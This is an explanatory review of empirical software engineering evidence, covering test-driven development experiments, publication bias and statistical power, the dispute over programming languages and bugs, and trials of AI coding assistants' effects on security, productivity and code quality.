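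The comparisons were fairly careful for a study of real projects. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the two teams in each comparison worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same senior manager. None of them knew during development that anyone would study them, so they had no reason to work differently for the researchers. The results are also unlikely to be luck, because if TDD made no difference, all four comparisons would favour it only one time in 16, and gaps this big would be rarer still.

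Nobody assigned TDD to teams at random, however, and a team that adopts a demanding testing method may already care more about quality. The study also counted only defects found before release, so it did not measure escaped defects. It is unclear how much testing the comparison teams did. A developer on the MSN project, writing on a Microsoft blog, described the alternative to TDD as "just hacking out code".

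These figures do not show whether the extra hours would have done more good if the teams had spent them on code review, because no team in the study spent the same time on another way of finding defects. The blogger Kelly thought the figures proved that TDD reduces bugs, and one of his readers raised this question. Müller's experiment on pair programming did compare methods given equal time, and there the advantage in quality disappeared.

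### Early experiments and the 2013 meta-analysis

Erdogmus and two colleagues (2005) tested the order of work more directly. Undergraduates built a program in small increments, with 11 writing each test before the code and 13 writing it afterwards. The test-first students wrote more tests, but the two groups did not differ significantly in quality or productivity. In both groups, students who wrote more tests were more productive.

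Experiments with professionals were rare. In *An Industry Experiment on the Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality*, Tosun, Dieste and colleagues found only three earlier ones in industry, and just one of those measured the quality of the finished code. George and Williams ran that one, with 24 professionals working in pairs on a program that scores bowling games. The TDD pairs passed about 18% more tests than pairs using a waterfall-like method, but took 5.2 hours on average, compared with 4.3. This seems to be the experiment whose control group wrote so few tests.

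Tosun and colleagues compared TDD with iterative test-last development in an experiment with 24 professionals at the security company F-Secure. They found no significant difference in quality. With TDD, the professionals got more done on a simple task but much less on a complex one that involved changing existing code. The gain on the simple task is doubtful because the professionals used TDD for a bowling exercise and test-last development for a different exercise about steering a Mars rover. Later experiments showed that people score much higher on the bowling exercise whichever method they use, although the researchers had thought the two were equally hard.

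In 2013, Rafique and Misic combined 27 studies in *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*. Overall, TDD had a small positive effect on quality and little or no effect on productivity. But industrial studies showed a much larger gain in quality than academic ones, and a much larger loss of productivity.

The split does not necessarily mean that TDD works better for professionals. Only eight of the 27 studies came from industry, and five of those were case studies, so comparing industry with universities partly means comparing real projects with controlled experiments. In academic studies, quality improved more when the TDD group put much more effort into testing than the control group did, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from having more tests. There were too few data to check for the same pattern in industry. Gains in quality also tended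 to be larger for larger tasks.

Other reviews have not settled the matter. Gross notes that two of them found larger quality improvements in the less rigorous studies. The reviews also drew on different evidence. *Reliability of Systematic Literatures Reviews on Test-Driven Development*, by Uyaguari, Acuña and colleagues, compared eight reviews that together cited 105 studies, and only 3% of the studies appeared in all eight.

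### Replications and process conformance

In *Conformance Factor in Test-driven Development*, Fucci, Turhan and Oivo repeated the Erdogmus experiment with 41 students, who had three hours to write the bowling program. Seven handed in nothing or code that would not run. Among the rest, the average quality score was 87.4 for the 18 students who used TDD and 89.9 for the 16 who tested after coding. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly seven points worse with TDD to two points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. An earlier replication by Fucci and Turhan, with 58 students, also found no significant difference in quality or productivity.

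Researchers can also bias a result unintentionally, for example by choosing an analysis that favours the answer they expect. To guard against this, a further replication by Fucci and colleagues in 2016 used blind analysis at several sites, in which the analysts did not know which results came from TDD. It again found no significant difference in quality.

A supporter of TDD could reply that many of the students were not following it. Fucci and colleagues measured process conformance, which is how closely people follow the practice under study, with a program that recorded what each student did in the code editor, such as editing a test, editing the code or running the tests. The program divided the work into short episodes and classified each by whether it followed the TDD sequence. (An earlier tool's classifications matched those of people who had watched video recordings of the work for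 85% to 89% of episodes.) On average, 67% of a student's episodes followed the sequence, but students ranged from 15% to 100%.

Low conformance makes a real effect look smaller. If full TDD raised quality by six points and the benefit grew in proportion to conformance, a group with 67% conformance would gain only four. But the students using TDD scored slightly lower than the others, and low conformance alone cannot reverse the direction of an effect.

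It is more informative to ask whether students who followed TDD more closely wrote better code. Fucci and colleagues fitted this line:

quality = 81.65 + 0.09 × conformance

A student who followed the sequence in every episode would therefore score 4.5 points higher than one who followed it in half of them. Conformance explained only 13% of the variation in quality, and the p-value was 0.09, meaning that if there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about 9% of the time. The researchers counted the result as significant because they had set their threshold at 10%, but it would not be significant at the usual 5%. *Impact of process conformance on the effects of test-driven development* (Fucci, Turhan and Oivo, 2014) reports that conformance did not significantly predict quality, productivity or the number of tests in data from 22 people in another study. The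 p-value for test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, was also 0.09, but this time the researchers counted it as no relationship. The evidence that stricter TDD produces better code is therefore weak. Better programmers may also find the sequence easier to follow, which would create a relationship even if the sequence had no effect.

A single conformance score cannot show which part of test-driven development matters. In a 2017 study of 39 professionals, which Karac and Turhan summarise, Fucci and colleagues looked separately at how long each work cycle lasted, how steady that length was, how much people refactored, and whether they wrote the test before the code. Short, steady cycles went with better quality and higher productivity. Once the researchers accounted for the length and steadiness of cycles, writing the test first made no difference.

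If short cycles improve code, TDD would look better than a method with large steps even if writing the test first had no value, because TDD pushes people into small steps. However, nobody randomly assigned the professionals to short or long cycles. Karac and Turhan also cite earlier research in which TDD experts worked in shorter and steadier cycles than novices. They regard this as support for the importance of cycle length, but it also suggests that short cycles might just be a sign of skill. The finding is stronger evidence against the importance of test order than for the benefit of short cycles.

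### Twelve experiments on novices

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. All compared TDD with iterative test-last development, used mostly the same tasks and measured quality in the same way. This removed several differences that had made earlier results hard to combine. The participants were new to both methods. They had two and a half hours for each task, and their score was the percentage of the researchers' hidden tests that their program passed.

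On average, people scored 7.1 points lower with TDD (95% interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher), which just misses statistical significance. The 12 results varied far more than chance would explain, with an I² of 68%. At one company the average fell from 68 with test-last development to 43 with TDD, while at another, with only eight participants, it rose from 50 to 68.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates TDD's disadvantage. The largest drop, 29 points, came from the second university. The published averages there for test-last development and the bowling exercise are identical, as are those for TDD and the Mars rover exercise. Every student therefore seems to have done bowling, the easier exercise, with test-last development and the Mars rover with TDD. Across the experiments, people scored about 20 points lower on the Mars rover, so most of the drop at this university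 may be due to the task rather than TDD. When Santos and colleagues analysed task and method together, TDD's disadvantage shrank to about four points on the Mars rover and three on bowling, and was not close to statistically significant.

Professionals lost 10 points with TDD and students lost 6. Santos and colleagues suggest that professionals may learn an unfamiliar method more slowly or have more to lose by giving up their usual one. But there were only 59 professionals, and the two intervals overlap almost entirely, so the effect may not differ between the groups.

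The scores were low, averaging around 40%. Santos and colleagues suspect that people with little testing experience spent so long writing tests that they had too little time left for the code. Both slow work and faulty work lower this kind of score, and Tosun and colleagues had used nearly the same measure for productivity. Some of the small disadvantage could therefore come from beginners working more slowly with TDD rather than making more mistakes. The experiments give little reason to expect better results from people who have just learned it.

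### Why the results conflict

The usual explanations for the conflict are that the experiments used novices and short tasks, and that the case studies used weak comparison groups and changed several practices at once. Data that Santos and colleagues collected on 36 earlier studies allow a rough test of these explanations. They could calculate a percentage difference in quality for 28 of the studies. The following table groups these differences by comparison method and setting, with positive numbers favouring TDD.

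| Comparison method and setting | Studies | Median difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative test-last | 4 | 0% | −3% to +96% |
| Waterfall, students | 12 | +7% | −39% to +62% |
| Waterfall, mostly professionals, small exercises | 4 | +15% | 0% to +267% |
| Waterfall, professional teams on industrial projects | 8 | +53% | +2% to +100% |

These percentages mix bug counts with test scores, and the eight industrial studies overlap because the IBM project appears both in its own report and in the work of Nagappan and colleagues. The medians are therefore only a rough guide.

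There is good evidence for the weak comparison group as an explanation. Three of the four studies that compared TDD with iterative test-last development found differences of 3% or less, and the fourth, at +96%, followed a single developer. The 12 later experiments with the same comparison did not find a benefit either. The IBM comparison was weak because, according to the report, the earlier developers had usually written no unit tests. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the student studies in the table also had waterfall comparison groups, and their results were much less favourable than those of industrial teams, with three studies finding TDD at least 30% worse.

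Other changes made alongside TDD may also explain some of the results. IBM introduced TDD together with daily automated testing. In George and Williams's experiment, both groups programmed in pairs, so it is hard to know whether the result applies to people working alone. The study of 39 professionals suggests that even within TDD, working in small steps may matter more than writing tests before code.

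Inexperience is a plausible explanation for the poor results in experiments. In the replication with 41 students, 70% of those who answered a questionnaire found TDD difficult to apply, and people struggling with a new method have less attention for the task. But many of the IBM engineers were also new to TDD, some did not know the programming language well, and their project still had about half the usual defects. If inexperience is the problem, a few months of practice may be enough to overcome it. None of the 12 experiments could test this, because everyone in them was a beginner.

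It is harder to tell whether short tasks hide the benefits of TDD. Rafique and Misic found larger gains on larger tasks, and regression tests are of little use in an afternoon's task because nobody returns to the code a year later. But most of the long studies also had professional teams and weak comparison groups, so their better results might have nothing to do with length. Karac and Turhan describe a study of Java projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in which only 0.8% appeared to follow TDD. Those projects had no fewer bug-fixing changes or reported problems than a comparison set. This is some evidence against a large long-term benefit, although careful teams may also find and record more of their bugs.

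Self-selection may also have affected all of the industrial results. Teams that say they use TDD often do not. Researchers who recorded the work of 416 developers found that they followed TDD in only 12% of the projects whose developers claimed to use it. Developers' accounts of TDD's success may therefore partly reflect something else, such as writing more tests or belonging to a team that takes testing seriously.

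A study could separate these explanations by following people experienced in TDD for several months and comparing them with equally experienced people who test in small steps after coding. For this reason, Santos and colleagues called for experiments with TDD experts.

Until then, how much a team can expect to gain from TDD depends on how it tests now. A team that rarely writes tests resembles the weak comparison group in the case studies, and TDD may help it simply by making sure that the tests exist. As Maximilien and Williams wrote, "With TDD, unit testing actually happens." A team that already tests its code in small steps has much less reason to expect an improvement from writing the tests first.

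## Why the studies disagreed and how methods changed, 2004 to 2023

While researchers were still running the first experiments on pair programming and test-driven development, some of them began to ask how software teams should choose their methods. Kitchenham, Dybå and Jørgensen (2004), in *Evidence-Based Software Engineering*, proposed adapting evidence-based medicine, in which doctors combine the best available research with their own experience and the patient's wishes. A software team would ask a specific question, look for every relevant study, judge how good each one is and weigh the answer against what it knows about its own project.

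A year later, Dybå, Kitchenham and Jørgensen made the case to working programmers, warning that teams ignoring the scientific evidence may adopt the wrong techniques. They expected any technique to suit some organisations and circumstances better than others.

The comparison with medicine has limits, as the 2004 paper acknowledged. A pill contains the same dose whoever hands it over, and in a good drug trial neither the patient nor the doctor knows who is getting the real drug. Pair programming depends on the skill of the pair, and nobody can pair without noticing. Enthusiasm can therefore affect the result, as it may have done at Utah, where every student in a pair had wanted to pair. (Surgeons have much the same problem, so software is not unique in this.)

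Kitchenham and colleagues also thought it hard to predict how well a technique would work once a team deployed it. A technique usually affects one stage of a long project, and later stages can undo its benefit. In the Finnish experiment, the pairing teams had fewer defects when they finished coding but more when they delivered the software. Programming tools also change quickly, and a vendor may replace one before anyone has finished testing it.

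### Small experiments and selective publication

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Jørgensen (2015) put the average power of software engineering studies at about 20%, or 30% at best, drawing on a 2006 review by Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg in *Are most published research findings in empirical software engineering wrong*. He suggested a minimum of 80%.

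Low power can make studies appear to disagree even when they measure the same thing. Suppose a practice really improves code by 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to the pooled estimate for pair programming. Many researchers test it, each with 20 people who use the practice and 20 who don't. The standard error of each result is

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means at least 0.62, about twice the true effect. Only 16% of the experiments will find a benefit that large, and their results will average almost 0.8. Nearly all the others will report no significant difference. If journals publish everything, the research will look contradictory. If they publish only the significant results, the practice will look more than two and a half times as effective as it is.

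With 175 people in each group, power rises to 80% and the significant results average 0.34, so selective publication does much less damage.

Jørgensen, Dybå and colleagues looked for signs of bias in 150 randomly selected experiments from 2002 to 2013 in *Incorrect results in software engineering experiments* (2016). The share of significant results was about twice what they would expect without bias. Jørgensen illustrated the expected share with 1,000 imaginary tests, half of them on effects that exist. At 30% power, researchers would detect 150 of the 500 real effects, and 25 of the other 500 tests would be significant by chance, for a total of 17.5%. In the actual studies, more than half of the tests were significant.

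Jørgensen then added some bias to the example. Suppose researchers turn a fifth of their non-significant results into significant ones by adjusting the analysis, and 40% of the remaining non-significant results go unpublished. That leaves 736 published results, of which 340 (46%) are significant. Of those 340, 120 (35%) are wrong. He concluded that at least a third of the significant results in the field were probably incorrect.

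Nobody knows what share of the tested effects are real, so one third is only a rough estimate. But the evidence of bias does not depend on that share, because even if every effect were real, tests with 30% power would be significant only 30% of the time. The other explanation for the excess of significant results is that true effects, and therefore power, are larger than Jørgensen assumed. He doubted this because published effects are inflated. Kampenes and colleagues had found a median effect size of 0.60, and he suggested that true effects are more like 0.2 to 0.4 (converted here from correlations).

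Jørgensen showed how easily flexible analysis produces a finding by constructing evidence that people with longer names write more complex texts. He took the first 20 publications that Google Scholar returned for "software engineering" and found a correlation of 0.58 (p = 0.007) between the length of the first author's surname and the complexity of the text. He had tried several measures of complexity and reported only the two that worked, switched to surnames after looking at the data, and dropped two publications, with a plausible excuse for each decision.

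Researchers running real experiments can make similar choices. *Publication Bias*, a review of experiments presented at a conference on software measurement, found that researchers often ran many tests and did not define their hypotheses. Researchers' preference for their own methods may also affect results. Studies of software cost estimation favoured models based on similar past projects over regression models. When Jørgensen removed the studies in which researchers had evaluated their own model, the remaining studies favoured regression.

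### The dispute over programming languages

Using records of past projects seems to avoid the problem of small samples. GitHub holds the histories of millions of projects as commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a short message describing it. In 2014, Ray, Posnett, Filkov and Devanbu used these histories to study whether some programming languages are associated with more bugs. They took the 50 most popular projects in each of 17 languages and dropped those with very few commits, which left 729 projects and about 1.5 million commits. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug", "fix" or "issue".

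They then estimated the effect of each language with a regression:

log(expected bug fixes) = b₀ + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + language effect

The effect for C++ was 0.23, meaning that C++ code had about 26% more bug fixes than average (e^0.23 ≈ 1.26) after adjustment for the other factors. Clojure, at −0.29, had about 25% fewer. Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average, six with more bug fixes and five with fewer. Ray and colleagues stressed that the effects were small, and language accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their model.

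Many later papers were less careful in citing the finding. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues found only four citations that described it as a correlation and 26 that implied that languages cause or prevent defects.

Berger and colleagues also reanalysed the data. The earliest commit labelled TypeScript dated from 2003, years before the language existed, because files of translated text also use the ".ts" ending. The data on V8, a JavaScript engine written mostly in C++, contained 2,907 JavaScript commits and only 23 in C or C++. Many of the JavaScript commits were tests for bugs in the missing C++ code, so the study had counted C++ bugs against JavaScript. The data also included 18 variants of the bitcoin software, which shared some commits.

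They then corrected for the number of tests. If 16 languages have no effect and researchers test each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but it also misses more real effects. A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

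| Analysis | Languages with a significant link to bug fixes |
|---|---|
| Original study, 2014 | 11 |
| Revised journal version, 2017 | 9 |
| Reanalysis with cleaned data | 9 |
| With false discovery rate correction | 7 |
| With Bonferroni correction instead | 5 |
| Also allowing for mislabelled commits | 4 |

These counts use a 5% threshold, except for the last, where Berger and colleagues used 1%. Of the four remaining languages, C++ had more bug fixes, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer.

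In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that the reanalysis had largely replicated their work. With the milder correction, seven of the nine languages in their 2017 version were still significant, and the other two narrowly missed, with p-values of 0.075. They also correctly pointed out a mistake in Berger and colleagues' claim that cleaning the data eliminated six of the original languages, since four of those six have p-values below 0.05 in the published results. Ray and colleagues have a good case on the number of languages, because much of the drop from 11 to 4 comes from the choice of correction and threshold.

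Their defence of the bug-fix labels is weaker. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check 400 commits, with three judging each one. Of the commits the original study had counted as bug fixes, 36% were not. One had the message "tabs to spaces formatting fixes". Another was counted because "infix", a term for operators such as the plus sign, contains "fix". Among the commits the original study had not counted, 11% were bug fixes.

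Ray and colleagues re-examined 12 of the supposed mistakes and judged ten to be real bug fixes. They also cited their own check, which had found the labels 84% accurate. In *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), Berger, Maj and colleagues answered that this check had tested only whether the software sorted known bug fixes into the right categories. They listed all 71 disputed commits, out of 197, and disagreed with their developers about only six. Without those six, a third of the labels would still be wrong.

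Errors like these shrink real differences if they are equally common everywhere. Suppose 400 of 1,000 commits in one language count as bug fixes and 320 of 1,000 in another, a gap of 25%. With the error rates that Berger and colleagues found, the true numbers would be

0.64 × 400 + 0.11 × 600 = 322

0.64 × 320 + 0.11 × 680 ≈ 280

The gap is now 15%. In the reanalysis, allowing for mislabelled commits reduced C++'s excess from about 30% to 17% and Clojure's advantage from 24% to 14%.

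But the errors were more common in some projects than in others. In one collection of PHP examples, 80% of the supposed bug fixes were something else, compared with 10% in a project called tengine. The keywords missed the most bug fixes in gocode, whose developers wrote that they had "closed" an issue rather than "fixed" it. If programmers in one language tend to word their messages differently, the method could create a difference between languages or hide one. It could also make coding agents look worse than people if agents write "fix" more often.

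Better records reduce this problem but may not remove it. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) found biases even in a commercial project with strict rules and nearly ideal records.

Both sides agreed that the effects were small and might not exist. Berger and colleagues compared C++ with Clojure, the two extremes, and found that the predicted ranges for individual projects overlapped substantially. Ray and colleagues had warned from the start that certain kinds of people might prefer certain languages, a form of confounding that could not be ruled out even with a million and a half commits.

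### What programmers believe, and why

*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of programmers' opinions, in which 564 people at Microsoft rated 16 claims from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They disagreed most about whether code quality depends on the programming language. They agreed most strongly that code review improves quality, with an average rating of 4.48. The paper calls this one of the best-supported findings in the field, which seems too generous because the apparent effect of review on escaped defects changed when other researchers reanalysed the Qt data.

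In the same survey, personal experience ranked first among the influences on people's strongest opinions, followed by colleagues, managers and trade magazines. Research papers ranked fifth out of six, ahead only of "other".

Devanbu and colleagues tested one belief against data from the respondents' own projects. Members of a large operating system project tended to think that teams spread across several locations write worse code, while members of a large web service project tended to think that distance makes no difference. Each project had around 8,000 developers in more than 100 buildings. The researchers used each project's conventions for commit messages to count the bug fixes in each file, then adjusted for file size, number of changes, number of developers and how much of the work one person had done.

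In both projects, location then explained almost none of the remaining variation. Files written mostly in one building had very slightly fewer bug fixes, but files written mostly in one country had very slightly more. Devanbu and colleagues concluded that the web service developers' beliefs matched the evidence but the operating system developers' beliefs did not.

The operating system developers may have noticed a real pattern, though. An earlier study of Windows Vista found 15% more defects in components that were not written mainly in one building, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the number of developers. People who work on such components would see more defects and could easily blame distance. If spreading a project across locations brings more developers to each file, adjusting for their number also removes part of the harm caused by distance from the estimate.

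*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth and colleagues, 2020) checked five other long-held beliefs about quality, productivity and experience against data from 1,356 developers and found clear support for only one. The data came from 1995 to 2006, so some of the beliefs may hold better or worse today.

### What the remedies can fix

Recruiting more people increases statistical power, but professionals are expensive. Several research groups can instead run a family of experiments, using the same design and combining their data, as the groups behind the 12 TDD experiments did. But any weakness in the shared design, such as the TDD family's reliance on beginners, affects all the results.

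In a crossover design, everyone uses both methods, one after the other. Researchers compare each person's two scores, so the large differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. If the correlation between a person's two scores is r, a crossover needs only (1 − r)/2 times as many people as an experiment with two separate groups for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover with 40 people is as precise as a two-group experiment with 200.

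When participants use both methods, the first can affect how they work with the second, which is called carry-over. Normally half the participants start with each method, which cancels out the general benefit of practice but not carry-over that runs mainly in one direction. Suppose TDD raises scores by ten points, and people who use it first keep half of that benefit when they switch to writing tests last. Their scores will differ by five points between the two methods, while the scores of people who use the opposite order will differ by the full ten. The average difference will be 7.5 points, so the experiment will underestimate TDD's effect by a quarter.

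Participants also need a different task for each method, because nobody can solve the same problem for the first time twice. Researchers then have to vary which task goes with each method, but the F-Secure experiment did not do this.

Preregistration addresses flexible analysis by having researchers publish their hypotheses, measures, analysis and rules for excluding data before they collect any. Jørgensen could not have preregistered his discovery about surnames without knowing in advance which measure would work. *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) describes how researchers form a hypothesis after seeing the data and report it alongside the others, which preregistration also exposes. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, so they cannot reject it for a disappointing result. Neither practice would have corrected the GitHub labels, because "infix" would still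 have counted as a bug fix if Ray and colleagues had preregistered their list of keywords.

In blind analysis, which Fucci and colleagues used for TDD, someone replaces the group names with codes, and the analyst decides what to exclude and which statistical test to run before learning which group is which. This partly makes up for not being able to blind participants, although it doesn't reduce the effect of their enthusiasm. The analyst can sometimes guess the groups anyway, for instance if one has written far more tests.

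Shared reporting standards would make errors in design and analysis easier to find and results easier to combine, though a fully documented study can still be badly designed. Most of the experiments that Kampenes and colleagues reviewed reported no effect size. Berger and colleagues spent more than six months recreating and checking the GitHub study, partly because some of the original code was missing. They recommended that researchers automate, document and share every step of an analysis.

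### Whether an average means anything

Some researchers doubt that better methods would produce a single answer. If the effect of a practice depends on the people, the task and the organisation, the average may not describe any real team. In the trial with the consultants, for example, the small overall gain in correctness combined a large gain for juniors on the complex design with a loss for intermediates on the simpler one. A manager who knew only the average would make the wrong decision for one of these groups.

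Results varied widely between studies of pair programming and TDD, which partly supports the view that the effects depend on context. But some of the variation came from differences in the research, such as the choice of comparison group, rather than from differences between teams. It is also easy to attribute chance variation to context. In the example with 20 people in each group, one experiment might find a benefit of 0.8 and the next almost nothing, and somebody could always point to a difference between the participants to explain the gap.

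Researchers can test whether context matters by naming the relevant groups in advance and comparing the effects between them. With equal groups, detecting a difference between two effects requires four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. For 80% power, an experiment needs about 350 people to detect an average benefit from pairing of 0.3 standard deviations, and about 1,400 to detect a benefit 0.3 standard deviations larger for juniors than for seniors, while the trial with the consultants had 295 people.

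## Trials of AI coding tools, 2022 to 2026

In 2021 GitHub released Copilot, which completes code as the user types. The first trials of such tools mostly measured speed. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the best known. In one, 95 freelancers wrote a small web server, and those with Copilot finished about 56% faster. In the other, which covered 4,867 developers at three companies, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks per week, though neither figure measures the quality of the code.

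A trial of a safeguard has to measure the same kind of work as a trial of an AI coding tool, so it will have many of the same difficulties.

### Security and confidence

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to solve five short programming problems in which it was easy to introduce a security flaw. One problem was to add a person's name and age to a database. The obvious solution pastes the name into the database command, which lets an attacker type a command in place of a name. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later coding agent of the same name), and 14 to work without it. Everyone could search the web.

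| Problem | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restrict access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The evidence is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the AI group's code was significantly less secure. The control group had only 14 people, so each counts for seven percentage points. After adjustment for programming experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer with AI were about half the odds without it (95% interval for the ratio roughly 0.28 to 1.02, p = 0.056). In the adjusted analysis, no single problem showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for running several tests.

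On all five problems, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those with the assistant, the people who trusted it most tended to have the insecure answers. Self-ratings alone would have made the assistant look helpful.

Later tools may have done better. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version launched in 2024. Two researchers checked each working solution against five security requirements. The averages were 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.077). AI seemed to help most with storing passwords, which 40% of developers did insecurely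 without it and about 19% with it. It made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, a less familiar weakness that lets another website trick a logged-in user's browser into sending requests. More than 90% of each group failed to prevent it.

Developers in all three groups rated the security of their work between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7, though on average they met fewer than half of the requirements. The AI groups were slightly more confident and their work was slightly more secure, so the study does not repeat Perry's finding that confidence and security moved in opposite directions. But Jost and colleagues excluded 30 people who broke the rules about which tools to use, then 21 solutions that did not work. Exclusions after assignment can make groups less comparable, and the free Gemini group lost the most people at both stages.

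Records of real work with coding agents show worse results. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that "vibe-coded" changes, in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone, according to an automatic scanner. However, the work was not assigned at random. Someone building a quick prototype may let the agent write all of it and also care little about security, which would raise the rate even if the agent's code were as secure as a person's.

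### METR's first trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to take part in a trial on open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.

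Randomizing by task means that each developer works under both conditions, as in a crossover experiment, so differences in ability matter less. Developers also defined each task before it was randomly assigned to a condition, so they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces afterwards, as they could in a study that counts completed pull requests. Counting lines of code would also have misled METR, because developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI.

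The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mainly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI allowed, but by the developers' own forecasts those tasks happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues therefore adjusted for difficulty, essentially by fitting

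log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The estimate of b was about 0.17, and e^0.17 ≈ 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, which suggests that they judged their work reasonably well in general and misjudged only AI's effect on how long it took.

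The developers also reported the hours behind the 19% figure, but those reports are more reliable than their estimates of AI's effect, because remembering how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions. METR also had screen recordings to check the hours against. The recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

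Becker and colleagues thought that the developers' familiarity with their projects contributed to the slowdown, and warned that the result might not apply to small or unfamiliar projects. The result also reflects the tools of early 2025. The gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect is probably the more lasting finding. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

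### What happens to the code later

A developer who finishes sooner may leave code that the next person struggles to change. Borg and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small recipe website, about half of them with AI assistants. In the second, 75 new people each received one of those solutions at random and added another feature without AI. The experiment began in late 2024. Most participants with AI used Copilot or ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an agent.

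People who inherited code from AI users took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, but the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the final code was nearly identical on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that penalises patterns known to make code hard to understand (8.49 against 8.44). Tests covered a median of 70% of the code in both groups. (The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth tool.)

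This is reassuring but not conclusive. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase for 80% power to detect a medium effect of half a standard deviation. With 75, power was about 57%, and only 17% for a small effect. The researchers also randomised only who received which code. In the first phase, they gave AI to people who already liked using it, and this group included more Java beginners. A difference between the two kinds of code could therefore come from the people who wrote it, though the researchers adjusted for this in part of their analysis. For the same reason, AI users' 31% shorter median time in the first phase is not a randomised result.

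He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed real projects for longer. They found 806 projects on GitHub that had added a settings file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period:

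effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If warnings rose from 100 to 150 in projects that adopted a tool and from 100 to 115 in similar projects without it, the method would attribute 35 of the extra 50 warnings to the tool. He and colleagues used a more elaborate version that accounts for projects adopting the tool in different months.

| Outcome | Estimated change after adopting Cursor |
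|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +29% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% |
| Duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +42% |

Static-analysis warnings are possible problems that a program finds by reading code without running it. Like complexity, they are a proxy measure, which is easy to count and stands in for the outcome of interest. In their study, He and colleagues did not count escaped defects.

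In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. The increase in output that a study found would therefore have depended heavily on which months it covered.

The comparison assumes that, without Cursor, adopters would have followed the same trend as the other projects. The two groups had similar trends beforehand, but a team might install Cursor because it is about to build something large, in which case part of the first month's surge would have happened anyway. A settings file also shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much the team used it.

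Some of the apparent decline in quality reflects larger programs, since more code usually means more warnings. When He and colleagues used a second model to account for each codebase's growth, adopting Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, and the increase in complexity shrank to about 9%.

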